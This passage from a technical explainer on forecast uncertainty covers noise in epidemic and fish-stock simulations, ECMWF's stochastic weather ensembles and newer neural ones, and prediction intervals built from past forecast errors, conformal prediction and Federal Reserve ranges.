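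They fitted the model with a *particle filter*, which estimates the hidden state of models too complicated for the Kalman filter. It runs many simulated epidemics, compares each with the newest case count, and replaces those that fit badly with copies of those that fit well. The filter can separate the two kinds of noise because a change in transmission persists into later weeks, while a reporting error affects only one count.

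Funk and colleagues entered the model in the Ebola Forecasting Challenge, a 2015 exercise with simulated outbreaks based on the one in Liberia. To forecast, they drew 10,000 sets of parameters and current conditions, but they held the transmission rate at its latest value in each run. Their forecasts therefore omitted the process noise they had included when fitting the model to past data.

In the scenario they report in detail, the 50% intervals contained 50% to 60% of the outcomes at short horizons and more than 70% at ten weeks, while the 95% intervals contained close to 95%. The reasoning so far would predict intervals that were too narrow. One reason they weren't is that the latest transmission rate was very uncertain, because infections take about two weeks to appear in the reports. An error in this rate compounds. If weekly growth is uncertain by ten percentage points, cases after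 ten weeks are uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, even without new shocks.

The forecasts were also increasingly too high, because transmission generally declined in these outbreaks while the forecasts held it constant. At ten weeks, fewer than 40% of outcomes exceeded the median forecast. Letting the rate continue its random walk would have made the intervals even wider without correcting this bias. Funk and colleagues suggest using a process that tends to return to an average, which would allow for future changes in transmission without the range growing indefinitely.

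A freely varying transmission rate can fit any epidemic curve, so a good fit can hide mistakes in the rest of the model. A forecaster should therefore check whether the fitted rate moves steadily in one direction. If it does, the "noise" probably contains a trend that the forecaster should model.

### Heavy tails and rare breaks

The normal distribution in step 4 makes very large shocks almost impossible. To allow for them, the forecaster can draw from a Student's t distribution with few degrees of freedom, rescaled to the right standard deviation. With three degrees of freedom, she divides each draw by √3. She can instead draw shocks at random from the past changes, but then no simulated year can be worse than the worst year on record.

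Heavy tails matter most at short horizons. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with shocks from t distributions with three and seven degrees of freedom. The heavy tails increased forecast errors mainly in the first few years, because over a longer period an extreme shock is only one among many. Heavy tails therefore couldn't explain why the observed errors were twice as large as expected at long horizons.

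A rare break much larger than the usual shocks has a more lasting effect. Suppose that each year the fish stock has a 2% chance of a disease that kills half the fish, on top of the ordinary shocks. In the simulation, the forecaster draws a random number each year to determine whether the disease occurs and, if it does, subtracts 0.69 from the log of the stock. The ten-year interval changes from 125–540 to about 77–522. The lower limit drops by more than a third, and the upper limit hardly changes.

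She couldn't have learned this risk from her own data, because a 25-year record has a 60% chance of containing no such disease. If the record does contain one, the usual calculation treats the collapse as an ordinary shock and widens the interval in both directions. Records of many similar stocks would give her a better estimate of how often collapses happen.

### Mixing several models

To mix models in one ensemble, the forecaster picks a model at random at the start of each run, with probabilities equal to the weights she gives them, and uses it for the whole run. If she picked again every year, each run would average over the models, and the ensemble's spread would leave out most of the uncertainty about which model is right.

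A simpler method takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit of all the models' intervals. Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, tested it on series from two forecasting competitions and a collection of tourism data. For seasonal series, its 95% intervals had better coverage than those of the individual models. For non-seasonal series, the intervals were still too narrow in all three collections. Some other intervals were far too wide, because one bad model can set a limit.

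This method also doesn't use the weights. In the earlier ten-year example, where the forecaster couldn't tell a trend line from a random walk, it would give the random walk's interval of 125 to 540 no matter how unlikely she thought the random walk was. The mixed ensemble gave 169 to 399 when the random walk had a weight of 20%.

For solar costs, the main alternative to a fixed yearly decline is the *experience curve*, or Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested it on 51 products with the same hindcasting method in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, and they also had to add correlated noise to match the observed errors. If production grows at a constant rate, the two models give the same forecast with the same error variance.

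Their hindcasts took future production as known. A real forecaster would have to simulate production too, which would widen her interval. The choice between the models matters when growth in production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a median cost for solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour with a fixed yearly decline, and $12 to $15 with Wright's law under plausible scenarios for production. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, so mixing the two models would widen the interval only modestly.

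A forecast can also combine lasting and temporary shocks. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that a country's costs for installation and non-module equipment return towards the global average over about five to seven years. A simulation for one country can therefore let shocks to global costs accumulate while the country's deviation from the global average fades.

### How much noise to add

These simulations depend on the shock size, and a short series gives only a rough estimate of it. If 25 yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the true shock size runs from 0.08 to 0.14. With five changes and the same standard deviation, it runs from 0.06 to 0.29. If a forecaster treats an estimate from five changes as exact, her nominal 95% intervals will contain the outcome about 88% of the time, even if the rest of her model is correct.

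Drawing the shock size in step 3 corrects for this. In the fish example, it widens the ten-year interval slightly, from 125–540 to 120–561. The effect is much larger with only five past changes, and similar series can help estimate the shock size. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. Their fitted line gives a shock size of about 0.10 for a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year. Solar's was 0.15, partly because prices moved far from their trend in the early 2000s. The line is therefore only a starting point for a new technology and doesn't replace its own record.

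Adding extra noise to be safe makes a forecast less useful. If the forecaster doubles the shock size in the fish example to 0.20, her ten-year interval runs from 60 to 1,124. It would almost certainly contain the outcome, but a fishery could not use it to decide whether to buy more boats.

Simulated values that could never occur also suggest a problem with the model. The wandering-drift model allows a stock of 100 fish to grow to 857,000 in 50 years, far more than the food supply could support. It is better to fix this by letting growth slow as the stock approaches the largest size its habitat can support, which lowers the upper limit decades ahead without changing the near-term shocks. Reducing the noise until the 50-year number looked reasonable would make next year's interval too narrow.

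## Adding randomness to large simulation models: weather forecasting

A weather model tracks millions of quantities, unlike the simulations so far, which tracked one at a time. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly calculates how temperature, humidity and wind at each point will change over the next few minutes. Such a model is deterministic. Adding process noise to it is harder than adding a yearly shock to a fish stock, because the noise has to vary plausibly from place to place. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has worked on this problem since the 1990s and has measured the results in detail.

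### Varying the starting state

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow, as in the toy population model. How fast they grow depends on the weather that day. In October 1987, British forecasters missed a violent storm over southern England, although their forecasts were useful on average. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Palmer, 2018), a history by one of the system's designers, uses this case to argue that people need a range of possible outcomes for each day.

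Since late 1992, ECMWF has run its model from many slightly different starting states. To create them, it calculates which disturbances would grow fastest over about two days and adds random combinations of these to its estimate of the current weather. Independent random noise at each grid point doesn't work well, because the model smooths it away before it can grow. ECMWF now also estimates the current weather several times with slightly different inputs and uses the differences between the results as additional disturbances.

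### Comparing spread with error

To check an ensemble, weather forecasters compare two numbers. The *ensemble spread* is the standard deviation of the members around their mean. The error is the distance between the actual weather and that mean. After averaging the squares of both over many forecasts and taking square roots, they compute

**spread–error ratio = ensemble spread / error of the ensemble mean**

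In an ideal ensemble, the actual weather behaves like one more member, so it is typically as far from the mean as the members are and the ratio is 1. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is too narrow. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) gives the usual correction for small ensembles, which multiplies the ratio by √((M + 1)/M) for M members. This raises the ratio by 5% with 10 members and by 1% with 50. If the errors are normal, a ratio of 0.85 means nominal 95% intervals cover about 90% of outcomes.

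ECMWF's early ensemble failed this check. By Palmer's account, it was somewhat too narrow outside the tropics by day 7 and much too narrow in the tropics by day 3. *Representing model uncertainty* (Shutts, 2011) explains that the ensemble's designers had assumed forecast errors came mainly from the starting state.

The model itself was the other source of error. Thunderstorms, turbulence and many clouds are smaller than a grid box, so the model replaces them with formulas, called *parametrisations*, that estimate their average effect from the average conditions in the box. Two boxes with the same average temperature and humidity can contain different thunderstorms, but the formula gives both the same heating. Since every ensemble member used the same formulas, no member included this variation.

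### Why ECMWF did not just vary the parameters

At the time, Britain's Met Office used the parameter-only approach in its climate ensembles, varying the parameters of these formulas. Palmer and his colleague Martin Miller rejected this approach for weather forecasts. Palmer argued that the formulas rest on drastic simplifications, so changing only their parameters would leave out much of the uncertainty. Miller worried that changing one process at a time would upset the balance between processes such as convection and radiation.

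ECMWF later tested parameter changes directly. Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues (2016) report in *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* that parameters varying randomly over about 2,000 km and three days produced more spread and better forecasts than parameters kept the same everywhere on Earth. They also did better than parameters varying over only 500 km and six hours. Noise that changes quickly tends to cancel out, much as independent yearly shocks add up to less than correlated ones.

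### Multiplying the tendencies by a random number

Palmer and Miller's alternative was to perturb the combined effect of all the parametrisations. ECMWF introduced it in October 1998, and it is now called the Stochastically Perturbed Parametrisation Tendencies scheme, or SPPT. A *tendency* is the rate at which a process changes a quantity, such as warming of 1°C in three hours. At each time step, every ensemble member does the following:

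1. Calculate the total tendency from the parametrised processes at each grid point.
2. Update a random map, r, that changes gradually over space and time. Each member has its own map.
3. Multiply the total tendency by 1 + r.
4. Add the result to the effects of the large-scale air flow, and start the next time step from the new state.

The last step makes this process noise, because the extra heat from a stronger thunderstorm stays in the simulated atmosphere.

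In the version that Leutbecher and colleagues describe, the map is the sum of three patterns. The strongest has a standard deviation of 0.52 and varies over about 500 km and six hours. The other two are weaker, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.06, but they last longer, for about three days and 30 days. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.55, so where the formulas give 1°C of warming, about two-thirds of the members warm by between 0.45°C and 1.55°C. The scheme limits r to between −1 and 1, so it never turns warming into cooling. It also reduces the noise near the ground and in the stratosphere.

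### What the noise changed

Leutbecher and colleagues compared ensembles with and without the noise in 46 forecasts from December 2014 to November 2015. Besides the spread, they measured the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which weather forecasters use much as others use the interval score:

**CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members**

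Lower scores are better. An ensemble scores worse if it is far from the outcome, too narrow or too wide. For a single forecast, the score is the absolute error.

For winds high in the troposphere, the noise increased the spread by up to just over 20% in the tropics and by less than 10% elsewhere. The CRPS improved by about 10% in the tropics and by up to 2% elsewhere. These figures include a second scheme, which feeds energy from small-scale motion back into the larger flow, but nearly all the gain came from SPPT. The error of the ensemble mean also fell. Noise can shift the average forecast as well as widen the range, because the atmosphere doesn't respond symmetrically to extra heating and cooling.

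SPPT has several faults. If strong heating from one process cancels strong cooling from another, the total tendency is zero and SPPT adds no noise, even though both processes are uncertain. It also assigns too much uncertainty to the steady cooling of clear air at night. It dried out the atmosphere in long climate simulations, and ECMWF added a correction in November 2016.

A newer scheme, Stochastically Perturbed Parametrisations (SPP), varies 20 parameters and variables inside the formulas over space and time. In the 2016 tests, it added about 65% as much spread as SPPT outside the tropics and more than SPPT in the tropics. Its forecasts were generally slightly less skilful than SPPT's, but they were better for temperature near the ground in the first days.

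More spread does not guarantee a better forecast. *Oceanic stochastic parametrizations in a seasonal forecast system* (2015) applied SPPT to an ocean model. The spread of sea-surface temperatures increased, but the ensemble-mean forecast improved only in the subtropical North Atlantic, and the model's bias worsened in some regions.

### Widening the ensemble by a fixed factor

ECMWF could have made the starting disturbances larger until the spread on day 7 was right. Palmer rejected this because the ensemble would then have been too wide in the first days.

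Stretching the finished ensemble by a fixed factor has a similar problem, because the factor needed varies with lead time and region. In the fish example, the parameter-only interval is 53% as wide as it should be at ten years, so multiplying its width on the log scale by 1.87 corrects it there. With the same factor, the one-year interval would still contain only 53% of outcomes, and the 25-year interval would contain 99%. In the weather model, the tropics needed more extra spread than other regions.

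Stretching also leaves the ensemble mean unchanged, so it can't reduce the mean's error as SPPT did. It can produce impossible values, such as negative rainfall. If the mean forecast is 2 mm of rain and one member is dry, widening the ensemble by 20% gives that member −0.4 mm. But stretching takes little computation, and a forecaster with enough past errors can use separate factors for each horizon and region.

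ECMWF still uses some inflation, tuning the size of its starting disturbances so that the ensemble's spread matches its errors, according to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026). Palmer shows that without the fast-growing disturbances, the ensemble would be much too narrow even with stochastic physics. A good spread–error ratio at ECMWF is therefore partly the result of tuning, and it doesn't prove that the ensemble represents each source of error at the right size.

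### Networks that forecast the average

Many recent weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. The first successful ones learned to minimise squared error. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, a weak, spread-out storm that matches neither outcome. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) shows such a network losing small-scale detail as it forecasts further ahead. These forecasts can still be very accurate on average, and ECMWF has run one operationally since February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025).

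Running such a network from several starting states does not restore the missing variation. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GraphCast, a deterministic network from Google DeepMind, and added extra disturbances to increase the spread. The ensemble was still consistently too narrow, and it beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on CRPS for only 27% of the combinations of variable, height and horizon.

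### Networks with noise inside

Newer networks draw random noise at every time step. At each 12-hour step, GenCast starts from pure noise and refines it into a plausible weather map, based on the two previous maps. In tests on 2019, it had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physical ensemble for 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, vertical level and lead time, and its spread–error ratio was usually close to 1.

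ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS adds noise to the network's internal layers and is trained on a slightly modified CRPS. In training, the network makes two or four forecasts from the same starting state. The first term of the score rewards forecasts close to the actual weather, and the second rewards differences among the forecasts, so the network learns how much its forecasts should vary. Lang and colleagues found it 5–20% better than the physical ensemble for most variables above the surface.

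*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind model made up of four independently trained networks. Each simulated future uses one network throughout, to represent uncertainty about the model, and draws new noise every six hours, to represent randomness in the weather. The fish simulation has the same structure, with one growth rate per run and a new shock each year. FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's on average.

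*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) obtained good calibration with much less computing. It consists of three networks that randomly switch off some of their internal connections at every step. Training took 2.7 GPU-days, compared with 896 GPU-days on a faster type of GPU for AIFS-CRPS. For 2022, its average CRPS was 8.3% better than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble, but FGN's was 6.3% better than Sonny-ENS's.

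The random switching creates most of its variation in the tropics, but the spread grows fastest in the storm tracks further north and south. The spread in one measure of air pressure grew 4.2-fold in under three days near 50°N and only 1.5-fold at the equator. This pattern closely follows where the real atmosphere is unstable, although nobody programmed it in, and a fixed inflation factor could not reproduce it.

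In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on 112 starting times in 2023 and 2024 and found ratios further from the ideal. The table includes their results.

| System | Test period | Horizon | Spread–error ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 2019 | Up to 15 days | Usually close to 1 | Price and colleagues |
| FGN | 2023 | Up to 15 days | Close to 1 | Alet and colleagues |
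| Sonny-ENS | 2020 and 2022 | 1–10 days | 0.99 | Cheon |
| AIFS-ENS, the operational AIFS-CRPS | 2023–2024 | 5 and 10 days | 0.82 and 0.84 | Adamov and colleagues |
| Atlas, from Nvidia | 2023–2024 | 5 and 10 days | 0.83 and 0.86 | Adamov and colleagues |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2023–2024 | 5 and 10 days | 0.87 and 0.90 | Adamov and colleagues |
| ECMWF physical ensemble | 2023–2024 | 5 and 10 days | 0.87 and 0.88 | Adamov and colleagues |

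If the errors were normal, ratios of 0.82 to 0.90 would mean that 95% intervals cover 89% to 92% of outcomes. That shortfall is modest compared with exponential smoothing, whose intervals cover 71% to 87%. The rows can't be ranked fairly because the tests used different years, variables and starting states.

An ensemble's spread depends heavily on its starting states. When Adamov and colleagues started all members of each learned ensemble from the same state, AIFS-ENS was too narrow. In operation it starts from ECMWF's perturbed states, and *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) found it substantially too wide at short horizons. Lang and colleagues had seen the same problem and suspected the starting perturbations, which ECMWF had enlarged to suit its physical model. In early tests, changing the size of the perturbations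 improved the match between spread and error.

Sonny-ENS also starts all its members from one state, and Cheon checked its forecasts against the same reconstruction of past weather that this state came from. A real forecast has to start from a less accurate estimate. When Cheon started from an operational estimate instead, the day-1 CRPS was 9–14% worse.

Forecast ranges for rain are still hard to get right. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared two versions of HRRRCast, a regional network. The version trained on CRPS had a better spread–error ratio for most variables, but both versions gave ranges that were too narrow for rainfall and radar echoes, where rare extreme values matter most.

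An ensemble can also have the wrong spread for an average over many locations even when its spread at each location is right. Adamov and colleagues turned four deterministic networks into ensembles by making small random changes to their weights and keeping those changes fixed for the whole forecast. At ten days, the ratio at individual grid points was between 0.94 and 1.11. For the average over the whole map, three of the four ensembles had ratios of 1.6, 2.5 and 3.2. A member with altered weights tends to be too warm or too cold everywhere, so its errors don't cancel in the average. Redrawing the changes every five days barely helped in the two cases where they tried it.

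### Why long-range forecasters cannot copy the tuning

Weather forecasters can adjust their noise this closely because they soon learn how large their errors were. Alet and colleagues tested FGN on 1,460 global forecasts, four a day throughout 2023. Price and colleagues trained GenCast on 40 years of weather, or about 29,000 half-day steps, whereas the forecaster with the fish stock has 25 yearly changes.

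With n independent forecasts and normal errors, the relative standard error of the spread–error ratio is roughly 1/√(2n). A seasonal forecasting experiment in *Stochastic Parameterization* (2015) used one start date a year from 1993 to 2009. With those 17 cases, the standard error is about 17%, too large to distinguish a ratio of 0.85 from 1. Distinguishing them reliably takes about 90 independent forecasts, which for ten-year-ahead forecasts of a single series would require about 900 years of data.

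Even within meteorology, calibration is worse where there is less feedback. Palmer notes that most ensemble forecasts up to about two weeks ahead are reliable, but many seasonal rainfall forecasts are far from reliable. He attributes this to errors in the models, which are harder to find and correct at that range.

Meteorologists can also estimate the noise without waiting for forecast errors. *Constraining stochastic parametrisation schemes using high-resolution simulations* (2019) averages detailed simulations over the larger grid boxes of a forecast model to measure the variation that the forecast model omits. Few economists or technology forecasters have a detailed model they can trust for this, so most depend on short records or on the pooled errors of many similar series.

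## Setting interval width from past forecast errors

A forecaster can also set the width of her intervals without modelling the noise. If her past forecasts three years ahead were typically off by 17%, she can assume the next one will be off by about as much. Those errors include the effects of shocks, a mistaken growth rate and a badly chosen model, so she doesn't have to estimate each effect separately.

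### From past errors to an interval

1. Collect old forecasts, or make hindcasts from many past dates.
2. Compute the forecast errors, on the log scale for the fish stock.
3. Group the errors by horizon.
4. At each horizon, find the percentiles of the errors and add them to the new forecast.

Suppose a forecaster has nine errors from fish forecasts three years ahead, each from a separate period. From lowest to highest, they are −0.27, −0.19, −0.10, −0.05, 0.01, 0.06, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.29. The next error could fall below the lowest, above the highest, or in one of the eight gaps between them. If these ten places are equally likely, the next error has an 80% chance of lying between −0.27 and 0.29. Her new forecast is 133, so her 80% interval runs from 102 to 178.

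Without assuming a distribution, she would need at least 39 errors for a 95% interval, to leave a one in 40 chance of falling beyond each end. She has only nine, so she can assume that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The square root of their average square is 0.167. Multiplying this by 2.26, the Student's t value for nine errors, gives a 95% interval of 91 to 194.

W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman published the percentile method in 1971. They refitted their model each time they added an observation and recorded how far its next forecasts missed. In *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, Gardner (1988) wrote that this was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used the method since, but computers have now removed most of the tedium.

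### Why errors on the fitted data are too small

Using the gaps between the fitted model and the data instead of hindcast errors makes intervals too narrow, because fitting chooses the parameters that make those gaps small. In an ordinary regression with k parameters and n data points, the variance of the gaps is about σ²(1 − k/n), while the variance of errors on new data is about σ²(1 + k/n). With five parameters and 25 points, the gaps are typically 18% smaller than the new errors, and a nominal 95% interval based on them covers about 89% of outcomes.

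Standard software corrects for part of this. It can't correct for later changes in the process or for a search through many candidate models, which also favours models that happen to fit the past. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* found that about the expected share of values fell outside the intervals on the fitted data, and far more did in actual forecasts.

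### When the model is wrong

In *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) tested how well past forecast errors make up for a bad model. They simulated series of 120 values and made each hindcast from the preceding 30 values. They then compared 80% intervals from the model's own formula with intervals based on the mean and standard deviation of the hindcast errors. The table gives average coverage for four of their tests. In the simulated series with fading shocks, 85% of each deviation remains after one step.

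| True process | Forecasting model | Formula, 1 step | Past errors, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks fade | Correct | 79% | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| Shocks fade | Random walk | 80% | 80% | 92% | 77% |
| Random walk | Shocks fade | 78% | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| Shocks fade | Correct, but always too high by one standard deviation of the shocks | 59% | 79% | 69% | 75% |

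Setting the width from past errors helps most when the forecaster has misjudged whether shocks accumulate or when her forecasts are consistently biased. It still leaves the ten-step intervals too narrow. Each ten-step interval uses 81 hindcast errors, but these overlap and span only about nine separate ten-step periods. Lee and Scholtes consider the method fairly robust up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 data points, but few yearly series are that long.

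They also prove that, for any forecasting model, coverage approaches the nominal level as the record lengthens, provided the process keeps the same statistical behaviour. Each hindcast must use the same amount of data. If the forecaster uses all the data available at each date, her early hindcasts have larger parameter errors than her current forecast does.

The width this method gives is an average over past conditions, so it can be too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* shows how much the coverage of nominal 95% intervals can vary by season, using data for 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. Intervals from a standard statistical distribution covered 93% of outcomes over the year, but 85% in winter and 99% in autumn. One version of intervals based on past errors had more even coverage,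 with 91% over the year and between 89% and 94% in every season, but another covered only 86% over the year.

### Gardner's wider limits

Gardner wanted a method that took less work than Williams and Goodman's. He fitted each model once, ran it through the same data at every horizon, and computed the standard deviation of the errors at each. These are errors on fitted data, so they are too small. He made up for this with the *Chebyshev inequality*, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

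**chance of an error more than k standard deviations from the mean ≤ 1/k²**

For a 95% interval, 1/k² must equal 0.05, so k is 4.47. Gardner's intervals are therefore 2.3 times as wide as intervals that use the same standard deviations but assume normal errors.

He tested both on 111 series from the M-competition, with 1,528 forecasts.

| Series | Chebyshev, nominal 95% | Normal, nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|
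| All 111 | 95.8% | 79.1% |
| Monthly | 95.9% | 80.3% |
| Quarterly | 95.7% | 71.7% |
| Annual | 83.3% | 63.3% |
| Fewer than 20 fitted values | 82.7% | 57.3% |

Coverage was 95.8% only because the standard deviations were too small and the multiplier was too large, and the two faults roughly cancelled. If the standard deviation is correct, the inequality guarantees *at least* 95% coverage, and for normal errors the intervals would cover more than 99.99%. Gardner gives much the same explanation and warns that the method may not work as well on other data. In the short annual series, the multiplier was not large enough to make up for the small standard deviations.

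If a forecaster applies the same multiplier to standard deviations that are already correct, her intervals will be too wide. With normal errors, her average interval score is 91% worse than with the right interval. Lee and Scholtes criticise the method for using fitted errors at all. Hindcast errors are a better starting point, and with them she doesn't need such a large multiplier to correct for fitting.

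### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns the counting argument from the fish example into a guarantee. In the usual version, the forecaster ranks the n past errors by absolute size. For a 95% interval, she multiplies n + 1 by 0.95 and rounds up to get a rank, k. She then adds and subtracts the k-th smallest absolute error. With the nine fish errors and an 80% interval, k is 8 and the eighth smallest error is 0.27, so the interval runs from 102 to 174.

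The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning every ordering of the past errors and the next one is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest past error is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 95%. The guarantee holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the forecasting model is wrong.

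With fewer than 19 errors, k is larger than n, and the only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinitely wide. With exactly 19, the largest past error sets the width. The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of past errors the forecaster might have collected. With 19 errors, about one set in ten gives an interval whose true coverage is below 89%.

Time series usually violate exchangeability because the order of the errors carries information. Large errors tend to cluster, as they do during a recession, so recent errors predict the size of the next one better than old errors do. Forecasts made in neighbouring years also share most of their shocks. If the shocks double in size after the forecaster has collected her errors, her interval is half as wide as it should be.

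### Adjusting the width after each miss

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction change the interval after every outcome. A common rule adjusts the *working miss rate*, the share of misses the forecaster allows when she picks an error from the ranking:

**next working miss rate = current working miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − miss)**

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the target miss rate is 5% and γ is 0.02. After a miss, the working rate drops from 5% to 3.1%, so the next interval is wider. After a hit, the working rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. Nineteen hits therefore cancel one miss, so the working rate stays level on average when 95% of outcomes fall inside their intervals.

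This rule doesn't need exchangeability. When the working rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so the rate rises again. The rate can't rise far above one because the interval is then empty and always misses, which brings the rate back down. Since the rate stays roughly between zero and one, the actual share of misses after N forecasts differs from the target by at most about 1/(γN).

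For γ = 0.02 and 1,000 forecasts, the difference is at most about five percentage points. For 100 forecasts it could be nearly 50, so the guarantee is of little use for yearly data. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the width fluctuate more. The bound also applies only to coverage, and intervals can have the right coverage and still be useless.

The error of a forecast made several steps ahead is known only after a delay. Someone who makes a ten-year forecast every year waits ten years to learn whether the first one missed, and by then she has issued nine more without that information. Adaptive rules are therefore much better suited to hourly electricity demand than to technology costs.

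### Are hindcasts worth the extra computing?

*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, August 2026) compared fitted errors with hindcast errors on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 competition. Each series had 324 values, and the study tested forecasts of the last 12, made one to 12 months ahead. The forecasts came from exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, a simple method that combines exponential smoothing with a trend.

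They turned the errors into forecast distributions in four ways: conformal prediction; the percentiles of the signed errors; *quantile regression*, which lets each percentile depend on the level of the forecast; and *GARCH*, which widens the distribution after large errors. The table shows each method's average improvement in CRPS over the software's default normal distributions.

| Method | Theta, fitted | Theta, hindcast | Smoothing, fitted | Smoothing, hindcast | ARIMA, fitted | ARIMA, hindcast |
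|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Signed percentiles | 3.1% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Quantile regression | 4.6% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| GARCH | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

Fitted errors did better in 11 of the 12 pairs, all except quantile regression with exponential smoothing. Their advantage generally grew with the horizon. For exponential smoothing, the best-ranked methods used hindcast errors at one and three months and fitted errors at six, nine and 12 months.

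This result seems to contradict the case against fitted errors because the test removed most of their disadvantages. Zaborowski and colleagues rescaled the fitted errors to match each model's estimated forecast error, which allows for the number of parameters. With about 300 months of data and few parameters, fitting also shrinks the errors very little. The hindcast method used 72 fewer errors, and its oldest errors came from models fitted to only 72 months. These were probably larger than the current model's errors, which is the problem Lee and Scholtes describe with growing samples.

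Both versions widened one-month errors with the model's formula instead of collecting separate errors at each horizon, so the comparison doesn't test the full Williams and Goodman method. For the same reason, the conformal guarantee doesn't extend past one month, even if the one-month errors are exchangeable. Zaborowski and colleagues scored the whole distribution and didn't report coverage, so the gains of up to 4.6% don't show how many outcomes fell outside 95% intervals.

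For a long monthly series, fitted errors with a proper correction seem good enough, and they take about 1/200 of the computing time that hindcasts do. A forecaster with 25 yearly values has much more reason to use hindcasts. Anyone who has kept their old forecasts already has the errors.

### The Federal Reserve's error ranges

The US Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) places a symmetric range around its policymakers' median forecast, with a width based on forecast errors from the previous 20 years. It also reports the range of the policymakers' individual forecasts, but that range measures how much they disagree and could be narrow even if all of them were wrong.

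Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* how the Federal Reserve calculates its forecast ranges. For each variable and horizon, it takes the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of each of several government and private forecasters. The range is the forecast plus or minus the average of these figures. If the errors are unbiased and symmetric, the range should contain about 70% of outcomes.

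In March 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) gave these ranges for economic growth:

| Year | Median forecast | 70% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.7% | 0.2% to 3.2% |
| 2026 | 1.8% | −0.2% to 3.8% |
| 2027 | 1.8% | −0.4% to 4.0% |

A reader used to 95% intervals could easily misread these. If the errors are normal, the 95% range for 2027 is about −2.5% to 6.1%.

The ranges widen only slightly with the horizon because they describe growth in a single year, whereas errors in the *level* of output accumulate. If the errors in the three years are independent, the 70% range for output at the end of 2027 is about 3.3% either side of the forecast, and wider if the errors tend to go in the same direction. Reifschneider and Tulip likewise found that errors for growth levelled off at about two percentage points and those for inflation at about one, while errors for unemployment and short-term interest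 rates kept growing with the horizon.

Using several forecasters adds less evidence than it seems to, because they make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was typically 0.85 to 0.98. At a correlation of 0.9, six forecasters give about as much information about the size of errors as 1.2 independent ones. Twenty years of forecasts also contain fewer than seven non-overlapping three-year periods.

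The width of the range also depends on which years the errors come from. Reifschneider and Tulip report that the 2008 financial crisis considerably increased the estimated uncertainty about economic activity and interest rates. Ranges calculated just before the crisis were therefore too narrow. The Federal Reserve partly addresses this by asking policymakers whether uncertainty is higher than past errors imply. From October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority said it was higher for growth and unemployment. Such judgements can indicate that a range based on past errors is too narrow, but not how much wider it should be.

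Symmetry can also fail. When interest rates are near zero, they can rise a lot but fall only a little, so a symmetric range includes rates that are almost impossible.

### US energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration projects energy prices, production and consumption decades ahead in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The outlook includes a reference case and several alternative scenarios but assigns them no probabilities. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested whether past forecast errors describe the uncertainty better than those scenarios. The study covered 18 quantities, starting with errors from before 2003 and testing on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, except 2009.

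The range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained an average of only 14% of outcomes over horizons of two to nine years. The agency doesn't intend the scenarios as prediction intervals, since each changes only one or a few assumptions, but readers who treat them as the plausible range will be wrong most of the time.

Kaack and colleagues compared four ways of putting a distribution around the reference case:

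| Distribution | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the spread of past errors | 9 |
| Percentiles of past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Normal, with the spread of past changes in the quantity | 3 |
| Percentiles of past errors, unshifted | 2 |

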